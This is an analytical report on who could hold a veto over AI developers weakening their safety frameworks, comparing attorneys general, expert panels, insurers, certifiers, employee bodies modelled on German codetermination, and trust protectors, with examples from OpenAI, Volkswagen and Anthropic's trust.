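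Each company still decides what its controls are for, so an auditor could correctly report that a weakened control was working as intended. The board committee might object to the weakening, but the accord does not require its consent.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 shows how much an outsider can obtain from a company that needs its approval. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, including OpenAI's nonprofit parent. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists the commitments that Kathy Jennings, the state's attorney general, demanded before she agreed not to object. California's attorney general signed a similar but more detailed memorandum with OpenAI (California Attorney General, 2025).

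OpenAI's own nonprofit holds most of the consent rights in these agreements. The attorneys general mainly receive notice. The table is based on the California memorandum.

| Decision | Whose consent OpenAI's company needs | What the California attorney general receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing the company's mission | The nonprofit's | 21 days' written notice |
| Selling control of the company | The nonprofit's | 21 days' written notice |
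| Reducing the nonprofit's special rights as a shareholder | The nonprofit's | 21 days' written notice |
| Taking actions related to safety and security | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | A copy of the contract that gives the committee this right, and of material amendments |
| Changing the SSC's authority | Not stated | Advance notice, with no fixed period |
| Ending the memorandum | The nonprofit's and the attorney general's | A right to refuse |

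The memorandum does not mention changes to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but it includes a promise to give the SSC "an effective approval right" over company actions related to safety and security. Loosening the framework could count as such an action. If so, the SSC is a second body that can veto such a change, though the framework's own rules on updates omit it. This is uncertain because the details depend partly on documents that OpenAI has not published, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the company's original plan.

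Even if the SSC has this veto, it is not an outside party, because most of its members also sit on the company's board. The nonprofit owned about 26% of the company after the restructuring and will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this deadline could bias the committee towards releasing models quickly.

The attorneys general can still go to court. The group reads the agreements as allowing the attorneys general, in principle, to intervene if the SSC failed, for commercial reasons, to stop a dangerous release. But a lawsuit is weaker than a veto, as is the board's power to reverse a change. An attorney general would also have to show that the decision broke a legal duty.

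Robert Weissman, who leads the consumer group Public Citizen, was more pessimistic. He called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. His objection raises serious doubts about the SSC's approval right, though a body can influence decisions without openly refusing anything.

The attorneys general seem to have had the most power before they agreed to the restructuring. OpenAI originally planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It dropped that plan after both offices pressured it, and it eventually accepted 20 conditions. Jennings's review took just over a year, which might be reasonable for restructuring a company but would be far too long for an ordinary policy change.

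Most other developers would find this arrangement difficult to copy. Anthropic, Google and Meta have no controlling charity for an attorney general to supervise, so they would have to grant a veto by contract, or a legislature would have to require one.

### The panel that was to verify AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed to let outside experts confirm whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI licensed only its pre-AGI technology to Microsoft, so declaring AGI could cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable models. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI, according to Fortune (2025).

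Under a new agreement with Microsoft that OpenAI (2025) announced, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore needed the panel's agreement before its declaration could change these terms.

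The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the two companies said that the process for determining AGI had not changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement did not mention the panel, but Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, inferred that the AGI clause had ended. The Brazilian business magazine Exame reported in *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) that the panel no longer existed. There is no public sign that the panel ever considered a claim.

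The companies apparently made the change for commercial reasons. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* summarises reporting by The Information that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service and Microsoft feared this would violate their contract. Once both companies preferred different terms, they could abolish the panel without asking its members or the public.

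A similar panel could work for safety frameworks if it had a narrower question to decide. Experts might disagree about what counts as AGI, but they could more easily judge whether a developer's evidence shows that a new safeguard protects a model at least as well as the old one. The developer should not make the contract with someone who would profit from loosening the framework, as an investor might. If it signed with an independent trust instead, and the contract could end only with the trust's agreement, the developer could not remove the panel as easily.

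### How the candidates compare

The table gives rough judgements of seven possible veto holders as they exist now. "Strong" is always the better score. Legal power means how easily the candidate could block or penalise a change under existing law or an ordinary contract. Legal protection means how safe the candidate would be from lawsuits over its decisions.

| Candidate | Independence | Expertise | Access to evidence | Speed | Legal power | Legal protection | Resistance to political or commercial pressure |
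| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State attorney general | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Weak |
| Government AI institute | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Accredited private auditor | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Expert panel | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
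| Insurer | Moderate | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Investor or lender | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Industry body or rival | Weak | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Weak |

The expert panel has no weak score, mainly because a contract could settle who appoints its members, what they can see and who pays if someone sues them. A badly written contract could make it weak on all three.

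*Government AI institutes* in Britain and the United States employ specialists who already test models before release. This testing happens largely by agreement with developers, so a developer could ignore an institute's view of its framework. Institutes also answer to ministers or the president. In 2025 the British and American governments both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, which suggests that a new government can quickly change the institutes' priorities.

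Secrecy is another concern with government bodies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports on a White House meeting in August 2026 that was meant to clear up confusion about rules for the most advanced models. The government did not publish the resulting rules, and smaller developers complained. If an institute refused changes under unpublished standards, outsiders could not tell whether it treated all developers alike.

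*Insurers* lose money when a customer causes harm, so they have some reason to oppose a dangerous loosening of its safety policy. They can also raise the premium or cancel coverage if a customer takes on more risk. But insurance policies cap payouts. Suppose a change adds a 0.1% chance per year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion would expect to lose only $1 million a year and might approve the change for a slightly higher premium.

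*Investors and lenders* have the most familiar legal tools. Loan contracts often forbid a borrower from selling major assets or taking on more debt without the lender's consent, and a similar clause could cover a safety framework. But investors usually gain from an earlier release, and they cannot lose more than they invested if there is a disaster. At OpenAI, shareholders can already remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, according to Not For Private Gain. Giving them a veto as well would add little protection against commercial pressure.

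### Why rivals are a risky choice

Another AI developer would understand a proposed change better than almost anyone, but it would have a reason to refuse a justified loosening of the policy that helped its competitor. Two developers might also trade approvals of each other's bad changes. Even limited cooperation between developers is difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic planned to test each other's models, but the deal collapsed after reaching the contract stage (Ehsan 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*).

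Antitrust law is another problem. If several developers agreed that none of them could release a model under looser rules without the others' consent, they would in effect be agreeing to limit competition. In 1978 the United States Supreme Court ruled on a similar case, in which an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The association argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous engineering. The court rejected this defence because antitrust law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is bad for the public.

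An industry body can reduce this risk but does not remove it. In 1980 an American fire safety association considered approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies. Any industry body with a veto over safety frameworks would therefore need strict rules about who can vote.

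Developers can use each other's knowledge more safely by adopting consent rules separately and letting rivals send technical evidence to an independent reviewer, who makes the decision. Ball (2025) similarly argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers need an intermediary to exchange safety information, because sharing it directly could violate antitrust law. The reviewer should not pass on release dates or prices, since companies could use these to coordinate.

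### Private certifiers

Ball proposed letting developers choose to be overseen by private bodies that the government authorises. A developer that met a body's standards would receive protection from certain lawsuits when customers misused its models. Several bodies would compete, so the government could compare their approaches and withdraw authorisation from any body whose approach was bad.

Ball mainly argues that traditional regulators are unlikely to adapt quickly enough. Private certifiers could also pay specialists more than a government agency can, and could examine a whole company instead of a single model. Ball considers examining the whole company important because developers update their models constantly, and a rule written for one kind of model may soon be out of date.

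His proposal would not by itself create a veto, but a legislature could add one by making a developer's legal protection depend on its certifier's consent to any loosening. This would deter the developer only if the protection was worth more to it than the change. A developer that valued the protection at $50 million but expected to earn $200 million from the looser policy would give up the protection and make the change. A contract or law that made the change ineffective without consent would be much stronger.

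The most serious problem with a certifier is that it may depend on fees from the company it examines, which gives it a reason to be lenient, especially if the company can hire a different certifier next year. Credit rating agencies faced this conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage investments that later failed.

Competition among certifiers can make the problem worse, because a developer can try one after another until one approves. If five certifiers each independently had a 20% chance of approving an unjustified loosening, the chance that at least one would approve it would be about 67%. A rule that tied the developer to one certifier for several years, or required it to disclose every refusal, would reduce this risk.

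Changing who chooses the auditor also helps. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat ordinarily hired the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors falsely reported that it was just within the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Pollution is much easier to measure than the risk from a new AI model, so checking the work of an AI developer's auditor would be harder.

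OpenAI's agreement with California lets the attorney general choose experts to review the major transactions that require 21 days' notice, and the nonprofit must pay their reasonable costs. A developer could similarly pay for a certifier chosen by its trust or a public body. The developer would also need to protect the certifier from lawsuits over honest decisions, because otherwise the certifier might approve whatever the richer party wanted.

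### Whether a state veto would invite political control

The democratic case for giving a government the veto is that the public bears much of the risk from a weaker safety policy, and voters can replace officials who protect them badly. A government can also hold a company to its promises for decades, as the British government did with *The Times* and *The Sunday Times*.

One objection to giving government officials a veto over safety policy changes is that they could use it to get something unrelated to safety. A developer might urgently need to replace an outdated safeguard, and an official could withhold consent until the company changed how its models answered political questions. Limiting the veto to changes that loosen the policy would not prevent this, because some of those changes are justified.

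California's agreement with OpenAI includes a mild example of mixed motives. It deals mainly with the nonprofit's mission, but it also commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in California after the restructuring and requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a move. These terms may help the state's economy, but they have little to do with AI safety. The National Rifle Association made a more serious accusation in another case, that a New York financial regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views on guns. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously let the lawsuit proceed, without deciding whether the accusation was true.

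A government might also approve too many changes. If its leaders wanted domestic companies to move faster than foreign rivals, they would probably let companies loosen their safety policies in most cases, and their veto would add little to the board's. Hindustan Times reported that after signing the accord, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. A committee whose members depended on one president's support could be too strict with companies he disliked and too lenient with the rest.

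A law could limit officials' influence by letting them refuse a change only on listed safety grounds, requiring written reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court. It could also keep officials out of individual decisions. The government would set standards for certifiers and remove those that broke them, while an independent trust chose one from the approved list. Officials could still influence the list, but they would find it harder to trade their consent to a particular change for a political favour.

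## Employees as a consenting body

Many of an AI developer's employees produce the evidence that an outside reviewer would have to request. They know which tests ran late and which safeguards cause trouble in daily use. But they depend on the company for their salaries, and many own its shares, so it is uncertain how they would use a veto over its safety framework.

Germany has decades of experience with *codetermination*, the legal right of employees to take part in company decisions. Employees have seats on the boards of large companies and can elect works councils. Ordinarily, only the works councils have a right of consent.

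### Seats on the board

In large German companies, a supervisory board appoints and oversees the members of the management board, which runs the business. Germany's *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976) gives employees half the seats on the supervisory board of a company with more than 2,000 employees. In the largest companies, the supervisory board has ten members for the shareholders, seven for the workforce and three for trade unions.

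Holding half the seats does not give employees a veto. If a vote is tied, the board votes again, and if the second vote is also tied, the chair casts an extra vote. Electing a chair takes a two-thirds majority, but if no candidate reaches it, the shareholders' representatives choose the chair. On a board of twenty, a united shareholder side can therefore win by 11 votes to 10. Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the Act in 1979, partly because shareholders kept this final say.

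The chair's extra vote helps the shareholders only if they stay united. If one of their ten representatives sides with the employees, the proposal fails 11 to 9, and a single abstention also defeats it. Under such a rule at an AI developer, one shareholder director worried about loosening the safety policy could block the change with the employees' support. In practice, shareholders often stay united. IG Metall, the German metalworkers' union, complains that chairs have used the extra vote too often in recent years to override employees, and wants the extra vote abolished.

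Employees can delay some decisions even when they cannot block them. The supervisory board needs a two-thirds majority to appoint a manager at the first attempt. If it falls short, a committee with members from both sides has a month to propose someone. The board can then decide by a simple majority, and the chair gets an extra vote only if that vote also fails. An AI developer could require a similar month of negotiation before loosening its framework over employees' objections.

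### Works councils

A works council represents the employees of a particular workplace and is separate from the supervisory board. The employer needs the council's consent on certain matters, including working hours, technology for monitoring staff, and guidelines for choosing whom to hire or dismiss. If the two sides cannot agree on one of these, a conciliation committee usually decides, so the council cannot always prevent a change.

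The council's power depends on the subject. In companies with more than twenty eligible voters, the employer needs the council's consent to hire someone, but the council can refuse only for one of six listed reasons. It must object in writing within a week, or the law treats it as having agreed. The employer must inform and consult the council about new working procedures, including the use of AI, but does not need its consent.

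An AI developer could let employees veto a safety policy change only for listed reasons, to stop them from using the veto to win higher pay. Treating a week's silence as consent would be riskier, because a week is very little time to assess a new safety framework.

The German list mostly covers how a company treats its staff. It includes rules on workplace accidents, for example, but not the danger that a model might help a stranger build a biological weapon. A German AI developer could therefore probably loosen its safeguards against misuse without its works council's consent.

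### Volkswagen's stronger rule

Employee directors at Volkswagen can veto some decisions. Steitz and Waldersee's *Explainer-Volkswagen Law* describes a 1960 law that requires two-thirds of the supervisory board to approve building or moving a plant. On a board of twenty, approval takes 14 votes, so seven opponents can block a proposal. The ten employee representatives can block one on their own, even if three of them support it. However, the law does not specifically mention closing a plant.

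The employees did not need this rule in July 2026, when chief executive Oliver Blume proposed a restructuring that reportedly put four German plants at risk. The board rejected it by 12 votes to 7, according to press reports summarised in dpa-AFX's *Sparpaket im VW-Aufsichtsrat durchgefallen* (2026). The state of Lower Saxony, which owns a fifth of the voting shares and has two board seats, sided with the employees, and one shareholder seat was vacant.

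Management then considered asking shareholders to approve the plan, since employees have no vote at a shareholder meeting. The Volkswagen law requires more than 80% of shareholders to approve major changes, which would have let Lower Saxony block the plan. But people familiar with the matter said management might rely on another law that requires only 75%, according to Reuters' *Explainer-Can Volkswagen sidestep board opposition to push through its overhaul?* (2026). Doing so would probably have led to a long legal dispute.

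Eight weeks after the rejection, the board approved a compromise with 50,000 job cuts, doubling the group's reductions since late 2024. Labour leaders said the compromise had prevented a "dangerous escalation", according to The Irish Times' *Volkswagen approves plan to cut 50,000 jobs in broad overhaul* (2026). Blume had originally wanted to double the cuts, so the employees' power forced management to negotiate but did not save those jobs. Critics think such negotiations take too much time. Hindustan Times' *Volkswagen Fights Chinese Competition—and Its Own Board—in Battle to Survive* describes the company's governance as a "speed limit on change" in a fast-moving industry.

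Volkswagen's employees were defending their own jobs and towns, while a safety framework mainly protects other people. The company's record on protecting outsiders is less encouraging. In 2015 American regulators revealed that its diesel cars contained software that cheated emissions tests, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had it. Employee representatives held half the seats on the supervisory board during those years, but the board did not uncover the fraud. The representatives may not have known about it.

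### What research on codetermination shows

The best evidence on employee board seats comes from a German reform in August 1994. Until then, even small stock corporations had to give employees one-third of the seats on their supervisory boards. The reform exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept the requirement for existing ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compares corporations founded before and after the change. It also compares limited liability companies founded in the same periods, which the reform did not affect, to check that the companies' ages do not explain the results.

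Corporations with employee directors had 40% to 50% more long-term capital, according to NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020). Some economists had expected employee directors to discourage investment by demanding higher pay once a company had invested. Jäger and colleagues found no effect on wages or on how much of a company's gains went to its workers, and no clear effect on profits, debt or borrowing costs. They suggest that investment may have risen because employees and shareholders could bargain over it, or because they talked to each other regularly.

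Later reviews have reached similar conclusions. In *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer reviewed studies from several European countries and found that codetermination had zero or slightly positive effects on workers and companies. One of their explanations was that the laws give workers little real authority.

These findings are some evidence against the fear that employee directors would damage an AI developer's business. But shareholders can easily outvote directors who hold a third of the seats, so the studies do not show what would happen if employees had a veto. They also measured wages and investment rather than safety. If the effects are small because employee directors rarely change a decision, a few board seats would do little to protect a safety framework either.

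### Whether AI employees would resist a loosening

#### Letters and resignations

Some AI employees have taken personal risks to raise safety concerns. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbade criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked for protection for people who went public after other channels had failed.

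Several safety researchers had left OpenAI that spring. Jan Leike, who had co-led its work on controlling future AI systems much more capable than people, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' vested shares.

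In July 2026, AI employees signed another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", about the pace of AI development. Signing it is weaker evidence than giving up a fortune. An employee could want the whole industry to slow down but still vote to loosen their own company's framework, for example because they accepted Anthropic's argument that stopping alone would only help less careful rivals.

People who write letters or resign are also unlikely to be typical of their colleagues. If the most worried employees leave, those who remain may be more willing to vote for the next change.

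#### The November 2023 letter

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees helped defeat the board that was meant to check management. The directors dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. By Monday, more than 500 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had said it would hire them, unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. The number of signatories soon passed 700, and Altman was back within days.

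The staff had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. Colleagues could see who had signed, which may have made it uncomfortable to refuse. Some people probably signed out of loyalty to Altman, or because they thought OpenAI was about to collapse and that this would harm its mission.

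The letter was not a vote on safety policy, and the board had explained so little that employees could not judge whether it had good reasons. They might have acted differently in a secret vote on a specific proposal to loosen safety policy, if they had seen the evidence. Still, the episode gives serious reason to doubt that employees will oppose a popular chief executive when their savings are at stake.

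Employees have also successfully opposed their management. In 2018, thousands of Google's staff signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. But the employees had no veto over changes to this promise, and Google dropped it in February 2025.

#### Money, dismissal and knowledge

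Anthropic's employees held an estimated $232 billion in shares around the time of its listing, an average of about $44 million each, though holdings varied widely. If a typical employee had $5 million in shares, a delay that reduced the share price by 10% would cost them $500,000. An employee who expects a fall has a strong financial reason to vote to loosen the safety policy. Delays do not always lower the price, however, and Anthropic's share price rose after its six-week postponement.

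Employees also risk their jobs and any shares they have not yet earned. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter did so anonymously. In most American states, an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason unless a contract or a specific law prevents it. German law, by contrast, forbids companies to disadvantage employee directors because of their role, including in their careers. Management cannot remove these directors. Removal takes either a three-quarters vote of the people who elected them or a decision by the union that nominated them.

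Employees' main advantage over outsiders is their knowledge. An engineer may know that colleagues routinely make exceptions to a safeguard that looks strict on paper. However, this knowledge is spread unevenly, and an employee who sells software to banks may know little more than a journalist about whether a biological test is reliable. Employees who know the tests well may also have designed the safeguards they are judging.

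The absorption rule applies to employees too. If the board is at 4 on the earlier scale and an independent trust is at 6, employees at 5 would not block any change that the other two accept. They would add protection at a company where only the board had a veto.

### Designs for employee consent

A developer could ask for consent from all its employees or a smaller group, or let employees call in someone else. As with other extra vetoes, it should require this step only for changes that loosen the safety policy.

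| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vote of all staff | Management would find it hard to influence everyone | Most voters lack expertise and may own shares |
| Elected safety council | Members can study confidential evidence | Management can try to win over a few people |
| Veto for safety staff only | Voters know the subject best | Management decides who works on safety |
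| Petition for outside review | A worried minority can act | Staff cannot block a change by themselves |

#### A vote of all staff

Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, 300 of whom work on safety. All 300 oppose a proposal to loosen the safety policy, but 60% of the other employees support it. If everyone votes, the proposal passes under a simple majority rule, by 2,820 votes to 2,180. It would fail under a two-thirds rule, because only 56% of employees support it.

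The ballot should be secret, so that neither managers nor colleagues can punish anyone for their vote. The developer should also require a minimum period of employment before someone can vote, since management could otherwise change the electorate by hiring quickly. Thousands of people cannot safely see every detail of how someone might steal or misuse a model, so they would have to vote on a summary, which management would probably write.

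#### An elected safety council

A council of nine could read the full evidence and question the people who ran the tests. In the same example, if staff elected the council by proportional representation, where each group's share of seats roughly matches its share of votes, the opponents would win about four seats with their 44% of the votes. They could then block any loosening of the policy if it needed seven of the nine votes. If staff instead elected all nine members by simple majority, the opponents might win no seats.

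Council members would need protection from dismissal, paid time for the work and perhaps a ban on special bonuses or promotions during their terms. In the United States, labour law forbids employers to dominate or finance organisations that negotiate with them over working conditions. A council might fall outside this rule if it dealt only with the risks of AI models to the public and did not discuss matters such as workloads or discipline.

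#### A veto for safety staff only

Requiring employees' consent would give a veto to the people who best understand the evidence. But they might also refuse a justified change because it would make their work less important, much as Volkswagen's employees defended their plants.

The more serious weakness is that management chooses the voters. If 170 of the 300 safety employees opposed loosening the policy, management could reverse the result by moving 41 supporters into the department. It could also close the department. OpenAI created Leike's team in July 2023 and dissolved it less than a year later, after he and his co-leader had resigned. A developer could set the list of voters several months before each proposal and keep people on it if they changed roles, but management would still control who joined in the long run.

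#### A petition for outside review

Employees could have the right to delay a loosening of the safety policy until an independent reviewer had examined it. German law already uses petitions in a similar way. Five percent of a company's eligible employees can demand a vote on how to elect their directors, and 5% of a workplace's staff can put a subject on the works council's agenda.

At a developer with 5,000 employees, a 5% threshold would mean 250 signatures. The 300 safety employees could reach that number on their own, but they could not block a justified change unless the reviewer agreed with them. The petition would also work if most employees cared more about their shares than about the framework.

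The threshold must not be so high that fear of retaliation keeps employees from reaching it. Four people then working at OpenAI signed the 2024 letter, far fewer than 5% of the company's staff, although a confidential petition would probably attract more support than a public letter. An outside organisation could collect the signatures and tell management only whether there were enough.

If the reviewer could only publish an opinion, the developer could wait for it and then adopt the change anyway. A stronger rule would keep the old framework in force unless the reviewer consented. The reviewer would then hold the veto and need to examine only changes that enough employees had challenged.

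## Trust protectors and consent-to-amend clauses

Private trust law has long had ways to let one person change a document only if another agrees. A *settlor* creates a trust by giving property to a trustee, who must manage it on the settlor's terms, usually for named beneficiaries. Those terms may need to change decades later, when the settlor is dead and the trustee may have selfish reasons for changing them. Many trust deeds therefore give a veto over changes to a *trust protector*, who is not the trustee but holds particular powers over the trust.

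### A typical clause

A simple clause might read:

> The Trustee may amend this deed with the Protector's prior written consent, but no one may amend clause 2 (the purpose of the trust) or this clause.

The trustee is the agenda setter because it writes the proposal, and the protector can only accept or refuse it. Requiring "prior" consent stops the trustee from acting first and asking later, and requiring "written" consent prevents arguments about whether a remark in a meeting counted. The last part protects the purpose even if the trustee and the protector both want to change it, which matters if they have come to think alike. It also prevents them from correcting a mistake in clause 2.

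The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have enacted in some form, lets a court change a trust's terms because of circumstances the settlor did not anticipate, if the change furthers the trust's purposes. The trust deed cannot remove this power. The Code also lets the beneficiaries of most private trusts ask for a change if they all agree, but the court must find that the change does not conflict with a material purpose of the trust. If the settlor is alive and also agrees, the change may conflict with a material purpose.

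### Where protectors came from and what they can do

Protectors became common in offshore trusts in the late twentieth century. Wealthy families gave property to trustee companies in places such as the Bahamas and the Cook Islands, and wanted someone they knew to watch those distant trustees. American lawyers later used protectors in domestic trusts meant to last for generations.

A protector may be able to replace the trustee, veto payments, move the trust to another jurisdiction, or amend the deed without the trustee, for example after a change in tax law. A protector who must consent to the trustee's amendments is a veto player, but if the protector can amend the deed alone, people who want a change have a second way to get it, and the terms may be less secure than if the deed had no protector.

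Delaware law governs Anthropic's trust. Delaware has not enacted the Uniform Trust Code, but it has its own statute on *advisers*, which covers anyone, including a protector, whom a deed authorises to direct, consent to or disapprove a trustee's decisions. The Uniform Directed Trust Act, a 2017 model law that Delaware has not enacted either, calls such people "trust directors".

### Whether a protector must act for others

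A *fiduciary* has a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit. Lawyers have long disputed whether protectors are fiduciaries. A protector who is not a fiduciary might be free to refuse a good amendment out of spite.

The Uniform Directed Trust Act gives a trust director the same duties as a trustee in a similar position, and the deed can reduce those duties only as far as it could reduce a trustee's. Delaware also treats advisers as fiduciaries unless the deed says otherwise. The main argument for removing the fiduciary duty is that people may refuse to serve if they could be sued. But without the duty, there may be no legal ground for challenging a trustee who consents to a weaker safety framework in return for a favour. An AI developer could keep the duty and protect trustees from paying damages for honest mistakes.

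Even if a protector is a fiduciary, it may be unclear how much independent judgement the role allows. In a 2021 case, *In the Matter of the X Trusts*, the Supreme Court of Bermuda held that the protectors should ask only whether a reasonable, properly informed trustee could make the proposed decision. Later that year, in a case about the Piedmont and Riviera trusts, Jersey's Royal Court held that protectors should judge for themselves and could refuse a reasonable proposal.

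The difference would be large at an AI developer. Suppose a framework is at 7 on the earlier strictness scale, the board proposes 4, and the trust's ideal point is 6. A trust that judges for itself would refuse, because it prefers 7 to 4. Under the narrow view, it would have to consent if a reasonable board could choose 4. The Bermuda case went to appeal, but whatever the higher courts decide, a developer can avoid the question by stating in the clause which role it intends the trust to have.

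### Silence, vacancies and capture

If a clause requires written consent, silence has the same effect as a refusal. Under Delaware's statute, a trustee who asks for consent and does not get it is not liable for the resulting losses, unless the trustee was grossly negligent or committed wilful misconduct. A deed can instead treat silence as consent after a set period, such as 30 days, much as German law does when a works council does not respond to a proposed hire. This keeps an idle protector from blocking every proposal, but it also lets a trustee get a long proposal through by sending it when the protector is unlikely to review it in time, such as just before the holidays.

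Most deeds name a successor for a protector who dies or resigns, or name someone to choose one. If the deed does neither, the Uniform Directed Trust Act applies the state's rules for replacing trustees. Under the Uniform Trust Code, the beneficiaries can then choose a replacement unanimously, and if they do not, a court appoints one.

Capture is harder to deal with because it leaves no vacancy to fill. A court can remove a trustee for a serious breach, unfitness or persistent failure to do the job, but none of these may apply to a protector who sincerely agrees with management. Letting someone replace the protector at will does not solve the problem, because that person could use the power to capture the position.

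*Minassian v. Rachins*, a Florida case, illustrates the risk. After Zaven Minassian died, his children sued his widow over how she had managed the family trust as trustee. During the lawsuit she used a power in the deed to appoint a protector, who amended the deed in a way that undermined the children's claim to be beneficiaries. The trial court rejected the amendment, but an appeals court upheld it in 2014. The judges found that the deed was ambiguous, that the protector had the power to correct ambiguities, and that the amendment matched what Minassian had intended.

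The protector may therefore have been right, but one side of a dispute had chosen the person who resolved a central part of it. A developer could prevent this by filling the position before any change is under discussion and giving management no part in the choice.

### When a court can override a refusal

Courts do not usually overrule a fiduciary because they would have decided differently, but they can intervene if a protector refuses consent in bad faith, for an improper purpose or without considering the proposal. For example, if a protector demanded an unrelated payment in return for consent, a court could set aside the refusal or remove the protector.

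Limiting court review to abusive refusals suits a safety framework fairly well, because a judge can recognise that a trustee is using a veto to extract money but is less able to judge whether a classifier blocks enough dangerous requests. The drawback is that even a quick lawsuit can take months, so a developer with an urgent and justified change would need a faster way to challenge an abusive refusal.

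### Trusts without beneficiaries

Purpose trusts have no beneficiaries who could ask a court to enforce them, so English judges traditionally refused to recognise most of them. They allowed charitable trusts, which the attorney general could enforce, and tolerated a few others, such as trusts to maintain a grave or care for an animal.

Modern statutes let the trust deed name an *enforcer*, who can sue the trustees. The Uniform Trust Code lets a court appoint one if the deed does not, but ordinarily limits the trust to 21 years. The choice of enforcer largely determines which failures lead to a lawsuit, because an enforcer who benefits from a failure is unlikely to sue over it.

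### The legal form of Anthropic's trust

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped draft the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a purpose trust under Delaware common law. Its purpose matches Anthropic's, so the trustees must balance profit, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's mission. The five voting trustees make the important decisions. A separate administrative trustee, a trust institution in Delaware, holds a few powers meant to ensure that Delaware's courts and law apply.

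The trust also has a consent-to-amend rule, under which important changes to it ordinarily need the agreement of the voting trustees and the stockholders, although a large enough supermajority of stockholders can act alone. Originally, the company's directors could agree to changes in place of the stockholders, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. This limit was sensible because directors chosen by the trustees would have been a weak check on them.

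According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before appointing new trustees. The trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but the company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit.

#### Who can enforce it

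The company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. If the trustees blocked a profitable release, management and investors would have a motive to sue, arguing that the trustees had ignored the financial side of their purpose. Management would have no reason to complain if the trustees approved everything, and few investors would complain either. The people whom an unsafe model might harm have no right to sue under the arrangement as the lawyers described it.

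Some stockholders might still object to passive trustees. Employees hold shares and may care about the mission, as may charities that own stock. But they would have to form a large enough group, and employees might hesitate to sue over the trustees' leniency towards their own employer.

Delaware lets stockholders sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its goals. At a listed company, those who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. The trust holds a single share with no economic rights, so it probably could not bring such a case alone. Replacing directors is its more practical remedy.

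#### What Anthropic published in 2026

For three years, outsiders had to rely on summaries of the trust agreement. On 22 October 2026, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* article in Bilanz, still described the trust's provisions as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed its prospectus with the trust agreement attached as Exhibit 99.1, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

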